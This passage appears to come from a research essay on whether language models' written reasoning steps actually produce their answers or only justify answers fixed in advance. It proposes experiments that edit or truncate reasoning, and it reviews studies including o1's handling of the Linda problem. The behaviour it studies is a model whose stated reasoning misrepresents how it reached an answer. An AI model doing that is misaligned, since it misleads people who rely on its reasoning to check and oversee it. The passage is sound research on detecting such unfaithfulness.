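The first experiment can't settle the question alone. A model that has memorised a puzzle might give the old answer when asked to answer immediately, but work through the old solution when allowed to write out steps. The second experiment distinguishes steps that record what the model recalls from steps it doesn't use. The third identifies steps written to justify an answer, because only in that case does the answer shape the steps.

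For the river crossing, researchers could replace the claim that the group can't cross together with a correct comparison of the group's weight and the boat's limit, delete everything after it and let Claude continue. Garcia's results suggest that the new step shouldn't say one crossing is enough, because Claude might just copy that. Researchers would also need to repeat the test with the original claim reworded but its meaning unchanged, since Claude might answer differently on a second attempt anyway.

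Some of these experiments have been run on other kinds of question. Li and colleagues ran the first on the car wash question and found that, before writing anything, most of their models already preferred walking a short distance. This is consistent with an answer fixed in advance, but they didn't alter any written steps. Jia and Mu ran a version of the second, but only on solutions that led to correct answers. Lindsey and colleagues ran the third on a cosine question, using the user's suggestion to influence the model. None of these studies applied the second or third experiment to a recited puzzle solution.

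Indirect evidence suggests that whether a model relies on its written steps to reach an answer varies with the question. On the hard edits in MATH-Perturb, most models' wrong answers rarely matched the original problem's answer. When a model applies a familiar method to new numbers and gets a new wrong answer, it can't have memorised that answer and probably needed the written steps to calculate it. When the wrong answer does match the original, the steps look more like a record of recall.

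In Jang and colleagues' early-stopping test, Qwen3-32B's later reasoning turned some right answers wrong, which also counts against the idea that the wrong answer is always fixed from the start.

Puzzles with short, famous answers are harder to judge. When o1 chose the bank teller in the easy version of the Linda problem, there was nothing to calculate, and it could have known the old answer before writing anything. Lanham and colleagues found that answers depended least on written steps where the model already did well without them, which makes it more plausible that o1's steps justified an answer it already had or went unused. But a model can also misread the question in its first sentence and then reason faithfully from that mistake. o1 may have done this, since it restated the original problem's options before it chose.
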